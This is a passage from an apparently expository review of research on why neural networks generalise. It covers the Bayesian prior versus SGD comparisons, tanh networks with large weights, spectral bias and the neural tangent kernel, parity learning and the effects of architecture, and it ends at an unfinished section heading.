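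$$\frac{P(f\mid S)}{P(g\mid S)}=\frac{P(f)}{P(g)}.$$

Training data rule out the functions that don't fit them without changing the relative odds of those that remain. For example, the 7-input perceptron with uniformly drawn weights computes OR 5,040 times as often as it copies the last bit. The two functions agree on 65 of the 128 strings: the 64 that end in 1 and the string of zeros. Among random draws that fit the labels of those strings, OR is still 5,040 times as frequent, whether the training set contains five of the strings or all 65.

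The denominator in Bayes' rule, $P(S)$, is the chance that a random network gets every training label right. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, which appeared in a journal in 2025, uses a bound that links it to the error rate $\epsilon$ on new inputs. With $m$ training examples, $P(S)\lesssim e^{-m\epsilon}$, or

$$\epsilon\lesssim\frac{1}{m}\ln\frac{1}{P(S)}.$$

If one random network in a million fits 64 labels, the error bound is about 22%. Under a uniform prior, $P(S)=2^{-64}$ and the bound is 69%, which is higher than the 50% error expected from random guessing.

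*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) defines $P_{\rm SGD}(f\mid S)$ as the probability that a network with random starting weights computes $f$ once SGD has fitted the training set $S$. This probability measures how many starting points lead to $f$, or the size of its "basin of attraction". The paper compares it with the Bayesian posterior, $P_{\rm B}(f\mid S)$, which measures how much of the space of weights computes $f$. The two need not agree, because many starting points could lead to a function that occupies only a tiny region of that space.

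### Counting what SGD finds

Mingard and colleagues estimated $P_{\rm SGD}$ by training many networks from fresh random weights, between 10,000 and a million in a typical experiment. They stopped each network after the first pass through the data at which it classified every training example correctly, and discarded runs that never did. They then recorded the labels each network gave to a fixed test set, and counted two networks as computing the same function if all these labels matched. They estimated each function's probability as the share of runs that produced it.

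This definition makes counting feasible, since nobody could compare two networks on all possible images. The tasks all had two classes and used data from handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, film reviews and measurements of the ionosphere. The networks included fully connected and convolutional ones, as well as LSTMs (an older type for sequences such as text).

Random sampling would almost never fit such training sets, so the paper estimated the Bayesian posterior using the Gaussian approximation for infinitely wide networks. With squared error, outputs could be drawn directly from the approximate posterior, turned into labels and counted in the same way as the SGD results. For cross-entropy, the more usual error measure for classification, the paper took the functions that training had found and calculated the posterior probability of each with a further approximation.

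The two sets of probabilities correlated closely across these architectures and datasets. $P_{\rm B}$ varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude among functions that fit the same training set, and SGD mostly found the few functions with the highest $P_{\rm B}$, most of which were simple and had low error. The correlation also held for four common variants of SGD (Adam, Adagrad, Adadelta and RMSprop). Mingard and colleagues concluded that SGD is not the main source of the bias that lets networks generalise.

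The evidence is best for functions that training finds often. A million runs can't measure probabilities much below one in a million, so the counts cover only the top few of those hundreds of orders of magnitude. With squared error, the comparison of probabilities includes only functions that both methods found. The experiments also used fairly wide networks so that the Gaussian approximation would be accurate. The paper mentions a 2020 study by Wenzel and colleagues that found larger differences when it used sampling to approximate Bayesian networks of finite width.

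The "almost" in the paper's full title refers to deviations that the authors call second-order. On the digits, the optimizers produced slightly but measurably different distributions. Changing the batch size changed Adam's distribution, and changing the learning rate could compensate. Adding max-pooling (a step that keeps only the largest value in each small patch of an image) to a convolutional network made the lowest-error function the authors found more probable under both random sampling and Adam.

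An older paper, *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017), also connects SGD with Bayesian inference, but its argument concerns weights. SGD with a constant learning rate moves towards an optimum and then keeps bouncing around it. With suitable settings, the points it visits approximate samples from a posterior over the weights. This doesn't obviously explain why the two distributions agree here, because Mingard and colleagues normally stopped training as soon as the network fitted the data. The agreement is an empirical finding, and it could fail for networks or tasks unlike those tested.

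### Weakening the bias on purpose

A correlation between simple priors and good predictions does not show that the prior causes the good predictions. Earlier work could not settle this because the bias of ReLU networks barely changes with the spread of the random weights. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* avoids this problem by using tanh units, whose output levels off at −1 and +1. When a deep tanh network has large weights, it enters a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. The simplicity bias is weaker in this regime.

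The networks had 7 inputs and 10 layers of 40 units, enough to express all $2^{128}$ functions. The experiment used 100 million random weight settings at each of several spreads $\sigma_w$ from 1 to 8. At $\sigma_w=1$ the prior looked much like that of a ReLU network, and it became less biased as $\sigma_w$ grew.

The training experiment used the two extremes, $\sigma_w=1$ and $\sigma_w=8$, and target functions of varying LZ complexity. Each network trained on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no errors on them, and was then tested on the other 64. Each target had 1,000 random starts. An unbiased learner served as the comparison. It picks uniformly among the functions that fit the training data, so it does no better than chance on the test inputs.

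On simple targets, the $\sigma_w=1$ network made far fewer errors than the $\sigma_w=8$ network. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both did badly on very complex targets. By the "no free lunch" theorems, both networks would do equally badly when averaged over all possible targets, so the advantage of the strongly biased $\sigma_w=1$ network depends entirely on the targets being simple.

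The function that the $\sigma_w=1$ network found most often was typically simpler than the target, while the functions that the $\sigma_w=8$ network found were typically more complex. A strong simplicity bias can therefore lead to a function that is too simple, even when the network has fitted half of all possible inputs perfectly.

Changing $\sigma_w$ also changes where training starts and how it proceeds, so worse results at $\sigma_w=8$ might reflect poor optimization. The authors addressed this by predicting the outcome of training without doing any. A function that is wrong on a fraction $\epsilon(f)$ of all inputs fits $m$ random examples with a probability of about $(1-\epsilon(f))^m$. With 64 examples, that is about 8% for a function with 5 errors among the 128 inputs, and $2^{-64}$ for one that is wrong on half of them. Averaged over training sets, Bayes' rule then becomes

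$$\langle P(f\mid S)\rangle\approx\frac{P(f)\,(1-\epsilon(f))^m}{\langle P(S)\rangle}.$$

There are too many functions to calculate this for each one, so they grouped the functions by complexity. They then multiplied each group's total prior probability by the average of $(1-\epsilon)^m$ over its five functions with the fewest errors. The prior depends only on the network, and the average depends only on the data.

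The product reproduced the main trends in the complexity of the functions SGD found, across both networks, three targets and several training set sizes. Using one or fifty functions at each level instead of five made little difference. The match is good evidence that the prior caused most of the gap, because the prediction uses no information about the optimizer. The test is coarse, however, because it compares only the complexity of the learned functions and doesn't check which function the network learned.

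### Why a slightly weaker bias fails

Even at $\sigma_w=8$ the network is heavily biased toward simple functions. Its simplest functions are, by the paper's estimate, about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. This bias is still too weak to offset the far greater number of complex functions.

The number of functions at complexity $K$ grows as about $2^K$. A prior that falls as $2^{-K}$ offsets this growth, so every complexity level has the same total probability $P(K)$. In samples from the $\sigma_w=1$ network, the distribution over LZ complexity was nearly flat. If the bias is weaker, with $P(f)\propto2^{-\alpha K(f)}$ and $\alpha<1$, then $P(K)\propto2^{(1-\alpha)K}$ grows exponentially, and a random network almost always computes a complex function. The samples at $\sigma_w=8$ fit this pattern.

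A rough calculation shows what this costs a learner. Let the target have complexity $K_t$, and suppose that the other functions have nothing in common with it, so that each fits $m$ labels by luck with probability $2^{-m}$. The wrong functions of complexity $K$ that fit then have a combined weight of $2^{(1-\alpha)K-m}$, against $2^{-\alpha K_t}$ for the target. When $\alpha=1$, every level contributes equally, and the target outweighs them all once $m$ is a little larger than $K_t$. When $\alpha$ is clearly below 1, the most complex functions dominate. Their complexity is about $2^n$ bits, the length of the truth table, so the target wins only if roughly

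$$m>\alpha K_t+(1-\alpha)\,2^n.$$

For a target of 20 bits, adding up all the levels gives these approximate numbers of training labels:

| Strength of bias $\alpha$ | 7-bit inputs (128 in all) | 11-bit inputs (2,048) | 20-bit inputs (1,048,576) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 31 | 40 |
| 0.99 | 28 | 47 | 10,500 |
| 0.9 | 35 | 227 | 105,000 |
| 0.5 | 76 | 1,036 | 524,000 |

The strength of the bias matters more as the input space grows. A slightly weaker bias makes little difference on 7-bit inputs, but on 20-bit inputs, lowering $\alpha$ by 1% raises the number of labels needed from 40 to about 10,500. This estimate is optimistic, because functions that differ from the target on only a few inputs fit the labels far more often than by chance.

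How close real networks come to $\alpha=1$ is less certain. The preprint of the same work, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), described the bias as "strong enough to counteract" the growth in the number of functions. In the journal version, the abstract changes this to "exactly counteracts", and the title is no longer a question. A nearly flat curve, measured with one compressor on 7-bit functions, supports the preprint's wording better. The table also suggests that 7-bit experiments are poorly suited to distinguishing $\alpha=1$ from $\alpha=0.99$.

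Attempts to make the bias much stronger than $2^{-K}$ failed. The paper notes that too strong a bias would cause the opposite problem, because the network would struggle to find complex functions even when the data require them.

### A learner with a complexity cap

Classical learning theory prevents overfitting by restricting which functions a learner may use. Another experiment, with 100 training inputs, imposed a similar restriction by discarding every solution whose LZ complexity exceeded a cap $K_M$. When the cap was below the target's complexity, the learners typically could not fit the training data. Errors on new inputs were lowest when the cap equalled the target's complexity.

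Raising the cap further affected the learners differently. The unbiased learner's error rose in a straight line, as a standard bound would suggest. With confidence $1-\delta$,

$$\epsilon\le\frac{\ln|\mathcal H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{m},$$

where $|\mathcal H|$ is the number of functions allowed. About $2^{K_M+1}$ functions lie under the cap, so the logarithm grows in proportion to $K_M$. With 100 examples and 95% confidence, the bound is about 18% for a cap of 20 bits and 73% for a cap of 100.

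The error of the $\sigma_w=1$ network hardly changed once the cap exceeded the target's complexity. In 10,000 samples it never produced a solution with a complexity much above 70, so a higher cap excluded nothing. The $\sigma_w=8$ network never produced one much below 70. The strongly biased $\sigma_w=1$ network thus behaves as if it had a suitable cap, even though it wasn't given the target's complexity. This partly explains why networks with far more weights than training examples don't always overfit. The number of functions a network can express is a poor guide to its errors if it almost never computes most of them.

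### Images, and the referees' objections

Part of the experiment was repeated with fully connected networks on two image sets, handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The networks trained on 1,000 digits or 5,000 photographs until they made no training errors. Errors on new images rose with $\sigma_w$ and with the number of layers, both of which push a tanh network further into the chaotic regime. When 25% or 50% of the digit labels were replaced with wrong ones, which makes the target more complex, the more biased network's advantage shrank, as it had for Boolean functions.

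They could not calculate the Bayesian prediction for these larger systems, so the image results lack the check that separated the prior from the difficulty of training. They argue instead from the similarity of the patterns. Their complexity measure for images was also closer to sensitivity than to description length.

The journal's *Peer Review File* shows that the referees disagreed about how much can be concluded from the small model. One recommended rejection twice, arguing that nobody uses a 10-layer network of width 40 on 7 Boolean inputs and that the image results were too preliminary. The authors replied by comparing their system to the Ising model, a drastically simplified model of magnets that still captures their essential behaviour. They also pointed to their calculations for infinitely wide networks, which gave similar posteriors, and added a network with 128 Boolean inputs.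 The reply is convincing about size, but it doesn't cover other kinds of network, such as transformers trained on text.

Another referee, who supported publication, asked twice for a statistical test of how well the predicted and observed distributions matched. The published paper's supplement gives quantitative measures of their similarity.

A third referee raised a more fundamental objection, asking what was left to explain when theory already explains much about infinitely wide networks. These networks behave like kernel methods, an older family of learners that predict from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, and they generalise well when the patterns they learn most easily match the target. The revised paper argues that kernel theory describes how a network's bias must align with the task but not why the two so often align. The referee then recommended publication. Kernel theory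 does leave that question open, but a bias towards simple functions answers it only if real tasks are simple in the same sense.

### How much is left for the optimizer

If generalisation comes mostly from the prior, other methods that fit the data should also find networks that generalise, even without gradient descent. Chiang and colleagues (2023) claim in their paper's title that generalisation "can be explained without the implicit bias of gradient descent". Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, cite that paper and one by Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) as evidence that networks found by random search generalise well.

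Ebtekar and colleagues also describe a possible reason, which Buzaglo and colleagues proved in 2024. In a wide network, the functions that a much narrower network could also compute take up a disproportionately large part of the space of weights. A random search for weights that fit the data is therefore more likely to land on one of these functions. Being computable by a narrow network is a kind of simplicity, since small networks can directly encode small logical circuits, but it is not the same as having a short program. Ebtekar and colleagues consider it open whether the effect extends to all short programs and what it means for practical optimizers.

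Random search experiments show that networks can generalise without gradient descent. Gradient descent may still help, and the Oxford group behind the Bayesian studies doesn't claim otherwise. The group distinguishes the question of why networks with so much capacity generalise at all from the question of why some generalise better than others, and offers the prior as an answer only to the first.

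The group suspects that feature learning, in which training changes the internal quantities that a network computes from its input, explains why some networks are better than others. In their reply to the referees, they point out that infinitely wide networks of the Gaussian kind don't learn features. The Bayesian side of the comparison with SGD uses the Gaussian approximation, so close agreement suggests that feature learning had little effect on those particular tasks. It probably matters more on larger datasets. The journal paper concedes that much of the recent progress in language models such as GPT-4, which attract most of the practical interest, "likely arises from optimizer-induced inductive biases".

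The effects of architecture and optimizer may also be hard to separate. A 2026 result by Jacot, summarised by Ebtekar and colleagues, relates a measure of weight size in residual networks (networks in which each layer adds a correction to its input) to the size of the smallest circuit for the same function. It is not yet clear whether optimizers keep this measure small. If they do, training itself would favour small circuits, on top of any bias in the prior.

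### Whether "simple" explains anything

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, raises a philosophical objection to such explanations and applies it to the 2025 paper by name. The code words in the coding-theorem argument exist for any probability distribution over functions, and they give probable functions short descriptions, whatever those functions are. Every predictor therefore has a bias towards simplicity in some language, so the finding that networks have one is uninformative without further detail.

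Ebtekar and colleagues give an example that makes the problem concrete. An unknown function maps the numbers 0 to 18 to the same range, and the data show that it sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess $f_1(x)=x$, which sends 0 to 0. But

$$f_2(x)=x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)\pmod{19}$$

fits equally well and sends 0 to 9. In ordinary notation $f_1$ is shorter. In a language that has $f_2$ as a basic operation, $f_1$ is the one that needs a correction term.

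The invariance theorem doesn't rule out such tricks, because its constant can be arbitrarily large. Sterkenburg criticizes the Oxford group's cautious suggestion that their prior resembles Solomonoff induction, an ideal, uncomputable method that considers all programs and gives shorter ones more weight. He argues that any computable method approximates Solomonoff induction for some choice of universal machine, so the resemblance explains little. He calls the match with a popular compressor "interesting and possibly significant", but treats it as a starting point. Researchers still need to find out which kinds of data suit the assumptions built into this prior.

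The objection is valid when "simple" is used without specifying a measure. It is weaker against the experiments because they use Lempel-Ziv complexity, which wasn't designed to describe neural networks. An arbitrary prior would have its own code, but that code need not agree with a standard compressor, so the experiments could have shown a mismatch. The experiments don't explain why real-world targets should also have low LZ complexity.

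Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity is relative and propose replacing it with accessibility, meaning how short a program is for someone who can already use all the information available to them. They prove that a version of Solomonoff induction with access to this information does almost as well as any rival, unless the rival's code already contains extra information about the data. They argue that past success can't justify a bias in the same way, because extrapolating from past problems to new ones is itself a learning problem that requires a bias. But their theorem applies to the ideal method, and they call the evidence that real networks approximate it preliminary.

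The Oxford results explain why a small network that can express every function still predicts well on simple targets, and they show that weakening its prior worsens those predictions roughly as Bayes' rule implies. They do not explain why real tasks suit the prior, nor do they guarantee that a network will learn the intended rule when a simpler function also fits.

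## Low frequencies are learned first

Comparing SGD with random sampling covers only the function a network has learned by the end of training. The best-documented bias in the order of learning is spectral bias, the tendency to fit the low frequencies of the target function before the high ones.

### A sum of ten sine waves

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained networks on a target whose frequencies they had chosen themselves. It is a curve on the interval from 0 to 1,

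$$g(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{10}A_i\sin(2\pi k_i z+\varphi_i),\qquad k_i=5,10,\dots,50,$$

with random phases $\varphi_i$. A ReLU network with 6 layers of 256 units learned it from 200 evenly spaced points over 80,000 training steps. Each step used all the points, so the random choice of batches could not affect the result. Every 100 steps, the authors measured how much of each of the ten waves the network's output contained.

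When all the waves had the same amplitude, the network fitted the lower frequencies first. A second version tested whether the network was just reducing the largest errors first. Amplitude now rose with frequency, from 0.1 at frequency 5 to 1 at frequency 50, so the highest-frequency wave contributed 100 times as much squared error as the lowest. The network still fitted the lower frequencies first.

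In another test, Rahaman and colleagues took networks already trained on a similar target, shifted their weights by a fixed distance in each of 100 random directions, and checked which waves remained. The high frequencies were lost at much smaller shifts than the low ones. They infer that the weight settings that express high frequencies occupy only a small volume of weight space. This fits the results for random weights, although the test covered only weights near those of trained networks.

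Xu, Zhang and Xiao (2018), in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain*, independently discovered the same effect and called it the frequency principle. The two preprints appeared within weeks of each other in mid-2018. In one experiment, they trained a network on a stepped version of $\sin x+2\sin 3x+3\sin 5x$. The fastest wave is again the strongest, but the network still learned the waves from slow to fast. They saw the same order with tanh and ReLU units, with one to tens of hidden layers, and with several training algorithms.

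Images are harder to test because nobody can compute a full Fourier transform over hundreds of pixel dimensions. The 2018 paper therefore measured frequency only along the direction in which the images vary most. *Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) added a method that covers all directions at once. It averages each image's label with those of similar images, then treats the average as the low-frequency part of the target and the remainder as the high-frequency part. On digits and small photographs, the networks fit the low-frequency part much sooner than the high-frequency part.

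Some iterative methods work in the opposite order. The 2019 paper also solved a differential equation with both a network and the Jacobi method, a classical procedure that improves a numerical solution step by step. The Jacobi method removed the high-frequency errors first.

### Frequency depends on how the inputs are laid out

"Frequency" can mean two things when the inputs are images. Image frequency is how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next, so a sharp edge has high image frequencies. Response frequency is how quickly the network's output changes as the pixel values change. Xu and colleagues stress that the frequency principle concerns response frequency. A task can have low response frequency even when its images are full of sharp edges, if small changes to the pixels rarely change the correct label.

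How easily a network learns high frequencies also depends on where the data lie in the input space. In another experiment, Rahaman and colleagues bent the interval into a closed curve in the plane, shaped like a flower with $L$ petals, and trained a network to reproduce waves of frequency 20 to 200 along the curve. The network learned the high frequencies more easily when the flower had more petals. A curve that winds in and out can cross the same slow wave in the plane many times, so a function that varies slowly over the plane can vary quickly along the curve.

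A rule therefore has a frequency only under a particular encoding of its inputs, just as it has a description length only in a particular programming language. Whether spectral bias favours the intended rule may thus depend partly on the encoding.

### The neural tangent kernel

The standard explanation for the order treats training as a linear process. Write $f(x)$ for the network's output on input $x$, and let gradient descent reduce the squared error $\tfrac12\sum_i(f(x_i)-y_i)^2$ over the training examples. Each weight moves in the direction that lowers this error, at a speed set by the learning rate $\eta$. A small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights changes the output on $x$ by about $\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\Delta\theta$, where the gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x)$ lists how strongly the output responds to each weight. Together, these two facts give the speed at which the output changes:

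$$\frac{df(x)}{dt}=-\eta\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big),\qquad K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

$K$ is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. It measures how much the output on $x$ changes when a weight change corrects the output on $x'$.

Now suppose that $K$ stays constant throughout training. The errors on the training examples form a vector $e$, which obeys $de/dt=-\eta Ke$. Certain patterns of error, the eigenvectors of $K$, keep their shape when multiplied by $K$ and are only rescaled by a factor $\lambda$, the eigenvalue. Any starting error is a sum of such patterns, and each shrinks independently of the others:

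$$e_j(t)=e_j(0)\,e^{-\eta\lambda_jt}.$$

With $\eta=1$, an error shrinks to 1% of its starting value in $\ln(100)/\lambda$ units of time, which is about 4.6 for a pattern with eigenvalue 1 and 460 for a pattern with eigenvalue 0.01. When the first pattern's error has shrunk to 1%, the second's is still at 95% of its starting value.

For typical networks, slowly varying patterns have the large eigenvalues. Nearby inputs usually have similar gradients, so $K$ is large for those pairs. Corrections from neighbouring examples therefore add up when the errors vary slowly and so have the same sign, but mostly cancel when the errors alternate in sign.

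A higher learning rate can't fix this. In *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, Yang and Salman (2019) use discrete steps of size $\alpha$ and a squared error without the factor of ½. Each step then multiplies the error in a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1-2\alpha\lambda$, and training diverges unless $\alpha$ is below 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue. With eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, one step can remove at most 2% of the slower error, so reducing that error to 1% of its initial size takes at least 228 steps.

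The kernel description is exact only for infinitely wide networks trained with a small learning rate. Each weight then moves so little that the gradients, and therefore $K$, hardly change. Yang and Salman cite extensive experiments in which the infinite-width limit also predicted the behaviour of finite networks, but they note that the kernel description stops applying when the learning rate is large. The description also fails when a network learns features, because that changes $K$.

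Other arguments besides the kernel one also support spectral bias. Xu and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer of tanh units. They proved that if the weights are small enough, the error at a lower frequency contributes more to the gradient of every weight than the error at a higher one, except in an exponentially small share of weight settings. This happens because tanh is smooth and so contains very little high-frequency content. *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* (2019) extends the analysis to deeper networks and other activation functions. For ReLU networks, Rahaman and colleagues point out that a strong high-frequency response requires large weights, and that weights grow only gradually during training. In their experiments, the norms of the weight matrices grew as the network fitted higher frequencies.

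### Parities on bit strings

Yang and Salman calculated the eigenvalues for fully connected networks whose inputs are all the strings of $d$ bits, coded as $+1$ and $-1$. The error patterns that shrink independently are the parities $\chi_S$, and the eigenvalue $\mu_k$ of a parity depends only on the number $k$ of bits in it. For long strings, $\mu_k$ is proportional to $d^{-k}$, so each extra bit makes a parity roughly $d$ times slower to learn. With 100 bits, learning the parity of three given bits would take about 10,000 times as long as learning to copy a single bit.

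The simplest kernel of this type has $\mu_k=\rho^k$ for some number $\rho$ below 1. With $\rho=\tfrac12$, 11-bit inputs and $\eta=1$, the error on FIRST falls to 1% after 9.2 units of time, whereas PARITY, with an eigenvalue of $1/2048$, takes about 9,400. MAJORITY has about 67% of its weight at frequency 1, which the network learns as fast as FIRST, and 6% in the parity of all 11 bits. The frequency-1 part is the sum of the inputs times 0.246, and its sign is correct on every string, so a network can classify every string correctly long before it has fitted the high frequencies.

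Yang and Salman prove for all fully connected networks only that the eigenvalues never increase from one even degree to the next, or from one odd degree to the next, so $\mu_3$ may be larger than $\mu_2$. The eigenvalues within either sequence can also be equal, and some activation functions with large weights make them nearly equal.

High-degree parities also far outnumber low-degree ones. On 128 bits there are 128 parities of one bit and 8,128 of two bits, so the two-bit parities can have more total weight even if each has a smaller eigenvalue.

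Yang and Salman compare the tangent kernel with the random-weight kernel, which describes infinitely wide networks with random weights and networks in which only the last layer trains. The tangent kernel usually gives a larger share of its weight to high degrees. In their experiments, training all layers worked better on complex targets than training only the last one. This qualifies the finding that SGD roughly follows the random-weight prior, because the Bayesian side of that comparison used the random-weight kernel. If Yang and Salman are right, ordinary training is somewhat less biased towards low frequencies than the prior.

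Networks that learn features may follow a different order. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) proposes a measure called the leap. A function's leap is the largest number of new bits that any one of its parities introduces, when the parities are listed in the order that makes this number smallest. The majority vote of three bits contains the three single bits and then their joint parity, so each term adds at most one new bit and the leap is 1. The parity of the same three bits has a leap of 3, because its only term introduces all three at once.

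They conjecture that when a function depends on only a few of $d$ bits, the training time grows as $d^{\max(\text{leap},2)}$, up to logarithmic factors. They prove a version of this for certain functions of Gaussian inputs and two-layer networks. With 100 bits, this suggests a training time on the order of 10,000 for the vote and a million for the parity. In the kernel picture, the cubic term of the vote would be as slow to learn as the parity, since both have degree 3. But a network that learns features can first find the relevant bits from the simpler terms. So a function may be easier to learn than its degree implies if its high-frequency part builds on lower-frequency parts.

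### From linear classifiers to deeper ones

The function a network learns early in training also looks simple by a measure that does not involve frequency. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) asked how much of a network's success a linear classifier (in effect, a perceptron with a threshold term) could explain.

Matching accuracies would not be enough, since two classifiers can be right equally often on different images. The paper uses mutual information, $I(F;Y)$, which measures how much the network's answer $F$ reveals about the correct label $Y$. It then subtracts what $F$ still reveals once the linear classifier's answer $L$ is known:

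$$\mu_Y(F;L)=I(F;Y)-I(F;Y\mid L).$$

If the network's predictions contain no useful information beyond the linear classifier's, the second term is zero and the linear classifier explains all of the network's performance.

One task was to separate the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the last five. When the network first performed as well as the linear classifier, the linear classifier explained 80% of the network's performance. A comparison classifier with the same accuracy but random errors would have explained 31%. The network then outperformed the linear classifier while keeping what the two had in common, even after it had fitted every training example. The paper reports similar behaviour on digits, on another split of CIFAR-10 and on an artificial task.

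Nakkiran and colleagues looked beyond linear classifiers by comparing an 18-layer network with convolutional networks of 2, 4 and 6 layers. The shallower networks explained the 18-layer network's early performance, then one after another stopped accounting for its further gains. When the 6-layer and 18-layer networks performed equally well, the smaller one explained 72% of the larger one's performance, against 40% for the random comparison. The stages were less distinct for the 4- and 6-layer networks than for the linear and 2-layer models, and the researchers acknowledge that the number of layers may be a poor measure of simplicity.

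They claim only that the early network mostly agrees with a linear classifier on typical images, not that it is linear. Its decision boundary may be complicated, especially away from the data. They leave open the question of why training starts this way.

They prove, in a simplified linear model, that later training need not erase the simple rule. One input coordinate gives the correct label except in a fraction $p$ of cases, and other coordinates allow the model to memorise the exceptions. From a suitable starting point, SGD fits all the training examples, and the model is still right on a fraction $1-p$ of new ones. This helps if the early rule is the intended one. If the rule is a shortcut, the result suggests that a network may keep using it even after fitting the training examples that contradict it.

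### Amplitudes before phases

A recent experiment concerns a different order of learning within images. Each wave in the Fourier transform of an image has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes where its crests lie. People see a noisy bird in an image that combines the amplitudes of a snake photograph with the phases of a bird photograph.

In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) trained a two-layer network to tell patches of cotton from patches of lace. They tested it on ordinary patches and on patches with phases swapped between the classes. Once the network began to learn, it did about equally well on both, so it was relying on amplitudes alone. Its performance on the swapped patches fell behind later, when it had started to use the phases. Ricci, Merger and Goldt distinguish this from spectral bias because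 the network learns amplitudes before phases regardless of the frequency of the wave. Amplitudes are simpler because they determine only how pairs of pixels vary together, while phases carry relationships among more pixels.

In their theory, if the inputs have $N$ pixels and all frequencies are equally strong, a single artificial neuron needs more than about $N^3$ examples to detect a difference that lies only in the phases. For patches of 16 by 16 pixels, $N^3$ is about 17 million. In natural images, amplitudes fall steadily as frequency rises, and this can reduce the number of examples needed to nearly proportional to $N$, even when the amplitudes carry no information about the label. Simulations with deep convolutional networks on photographs also showed faster learning. If a network is meant to recognise shapes, a rule based on amplitudes is a shortcut that it is likely to learn first.

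### When the high frequencies are fitted, and when they are not

The order in which a network learns frequencies doesn't determine its final function. In the kernel picture, the error on every pattern with a positive eigenvalue eventually reaches zero, so a network that trains long enough also fits the high frequencies in its training data. The final function depends on when training stops, how noisy the labels are, the initial weights and how densely the examples cover the inputs. *Spectral methods* (Belis, Bowles and colleagues, 2026) still describes spectral bias as a hypothesis about how deep learning works.

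Stopping training early helps when the high frequencies are mostly noise. In a 2018 paper, Xu and colleagues trained a network on 300 noisy samples of a stepped sine wave. Its error on new points fell until the network had learned the main wave, then rose as it began to fit the noise. Rahaman and colleagues added artificial waves to the labels of handwritten digits. Low-frequency waves harmed the network's best performance on clean labels, but high-frequency waves hardly affected it because the network fitted the digits before it fitted those waves.

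Belis and colleagues give a statistical reason why suppressing high frequencies often makes sense. In bit-string data from a smooth source, the true high-frequency coefficients are close to zero, but estimates from a finite sample have a similar absolute error for every coefficient, so the high-frequency estimates are mostly error. This reasoning assumes a smooth source. If the intended rule has real exceptions that show up at high frequencies, early stopping removes them along with the noise.

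The starting weights matter because the training data do not constrain the output everywhere. In the 2018 paper, networks with small initial weights began with a nearly flat output and predicted new points well. Networks with very large initial weights began with a rapidly fluctuating output. They fitted the training points too, but kept many of the fluctuations between them. Spectral bias was hard to see in these networks.

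With too few examples, a high-frequency wave can match a low-frequency one at every training point, an effect known as aliasing. On points spaced 1/200 apart, starting at zero, a sine wave of frequency 195 takes the same values as an upside-down sine wave of frequency 5. A network that learns the low-frequency wave has no training error left, so further training can't lead it to the high-frequency one. Only examples at other positions can show that the low-frequency wave is wrong.

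Networks fail to learn PARITY in a similar way. Xu and colleagues trained a network on a random sample of 200 of the 1,024 possible 10-bit strings. It fitted the sample, but over all the strings its output differed from PARITY at almost every frequency. PARITY has zero correlation with every parity of fewer bits over the full set, but in a random sample of 200 strings, chance correlations are typically about 0.06 in size. There are 386 parities of at most four bits (counting the constant) and only 200 labels, so some combination of these parities can generally fit the whole sample. A network that learns low frequencies first can use these chance correlations to fit the labels, which leaves little error from which to learn PARITY itself.

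## How architecture and activation function change the bias

Most of the networks described so far used ReLU units, and the tanh networks with large weights had a weaker bias. The simplicity bias might therefore belong to neural networks in general or only to certain designs. Studying popular networks cannot settle this, because researchers kept the designs that predicted well on their tasks. Several studies have therefore changed one component at a time and measured how the bias changed.

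### Scoring random networks

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, drew random weights for fully connected networks with two real-valued inputs and one output. They evaluated each network on a grid of 64 by 64 points, which turns its function into a small greyscale picture, and scored the picture in three ways. The first score is the average frequency of the waves in the picture, weighted by their strength:

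$$C(f)=\frac{\sum_k|\tilde f(k)|\,\|k\|}{\sum_k|\tilde f(k)|}.$$

The second score is the same average, with polynomials of increasing order instead of waves. The third is how well a Lempel-Ziv compressor shortened the sequence of outputs after they were rounded to ten levels. The scores correlated closely, so these experiments can't separate a preference for low frequencies from a preference for short descriptions.

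With ReLU units, almost every random network scored low on all three measures, regardless of its depth or weight size. Doubling the input to a ReLU doubles its output, so larger weights mostly stretch the function vertically without making it oscillate more. A tanh unit is nearly a straight line when its weights are small and nearly a step when they are large, and several layers of steps can produce a function that oscillates very often.

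| Component | Complexity of random networks |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Low at any depth and weight size |
| GELU, Swish, SELU (curves similar to ReLU) | Low, rising slightly with depth and weight size |
| Tanh, sine, Gaussian bump | Rises steeply with depth and weight size |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a fixed mean and spread | No longer depends on weight size |
| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | Close to the lowest level with any activation |
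| Multiplying internal values together, as attention layers do | Higher, even with ReLU |
| More units per layer | Unchanged |

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for any frequency. Its parameters are the amplitudes and phases of sine waves, so random settings produce white noise. They trained it on 40% of the pixels in a photograph. It fitted those pixels perfectly, but its predictions for the rest looked random. This network is a layer of sine units with fixed input weights, so not all neural networks have a simplicity bias.

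### A preferred level of complexity

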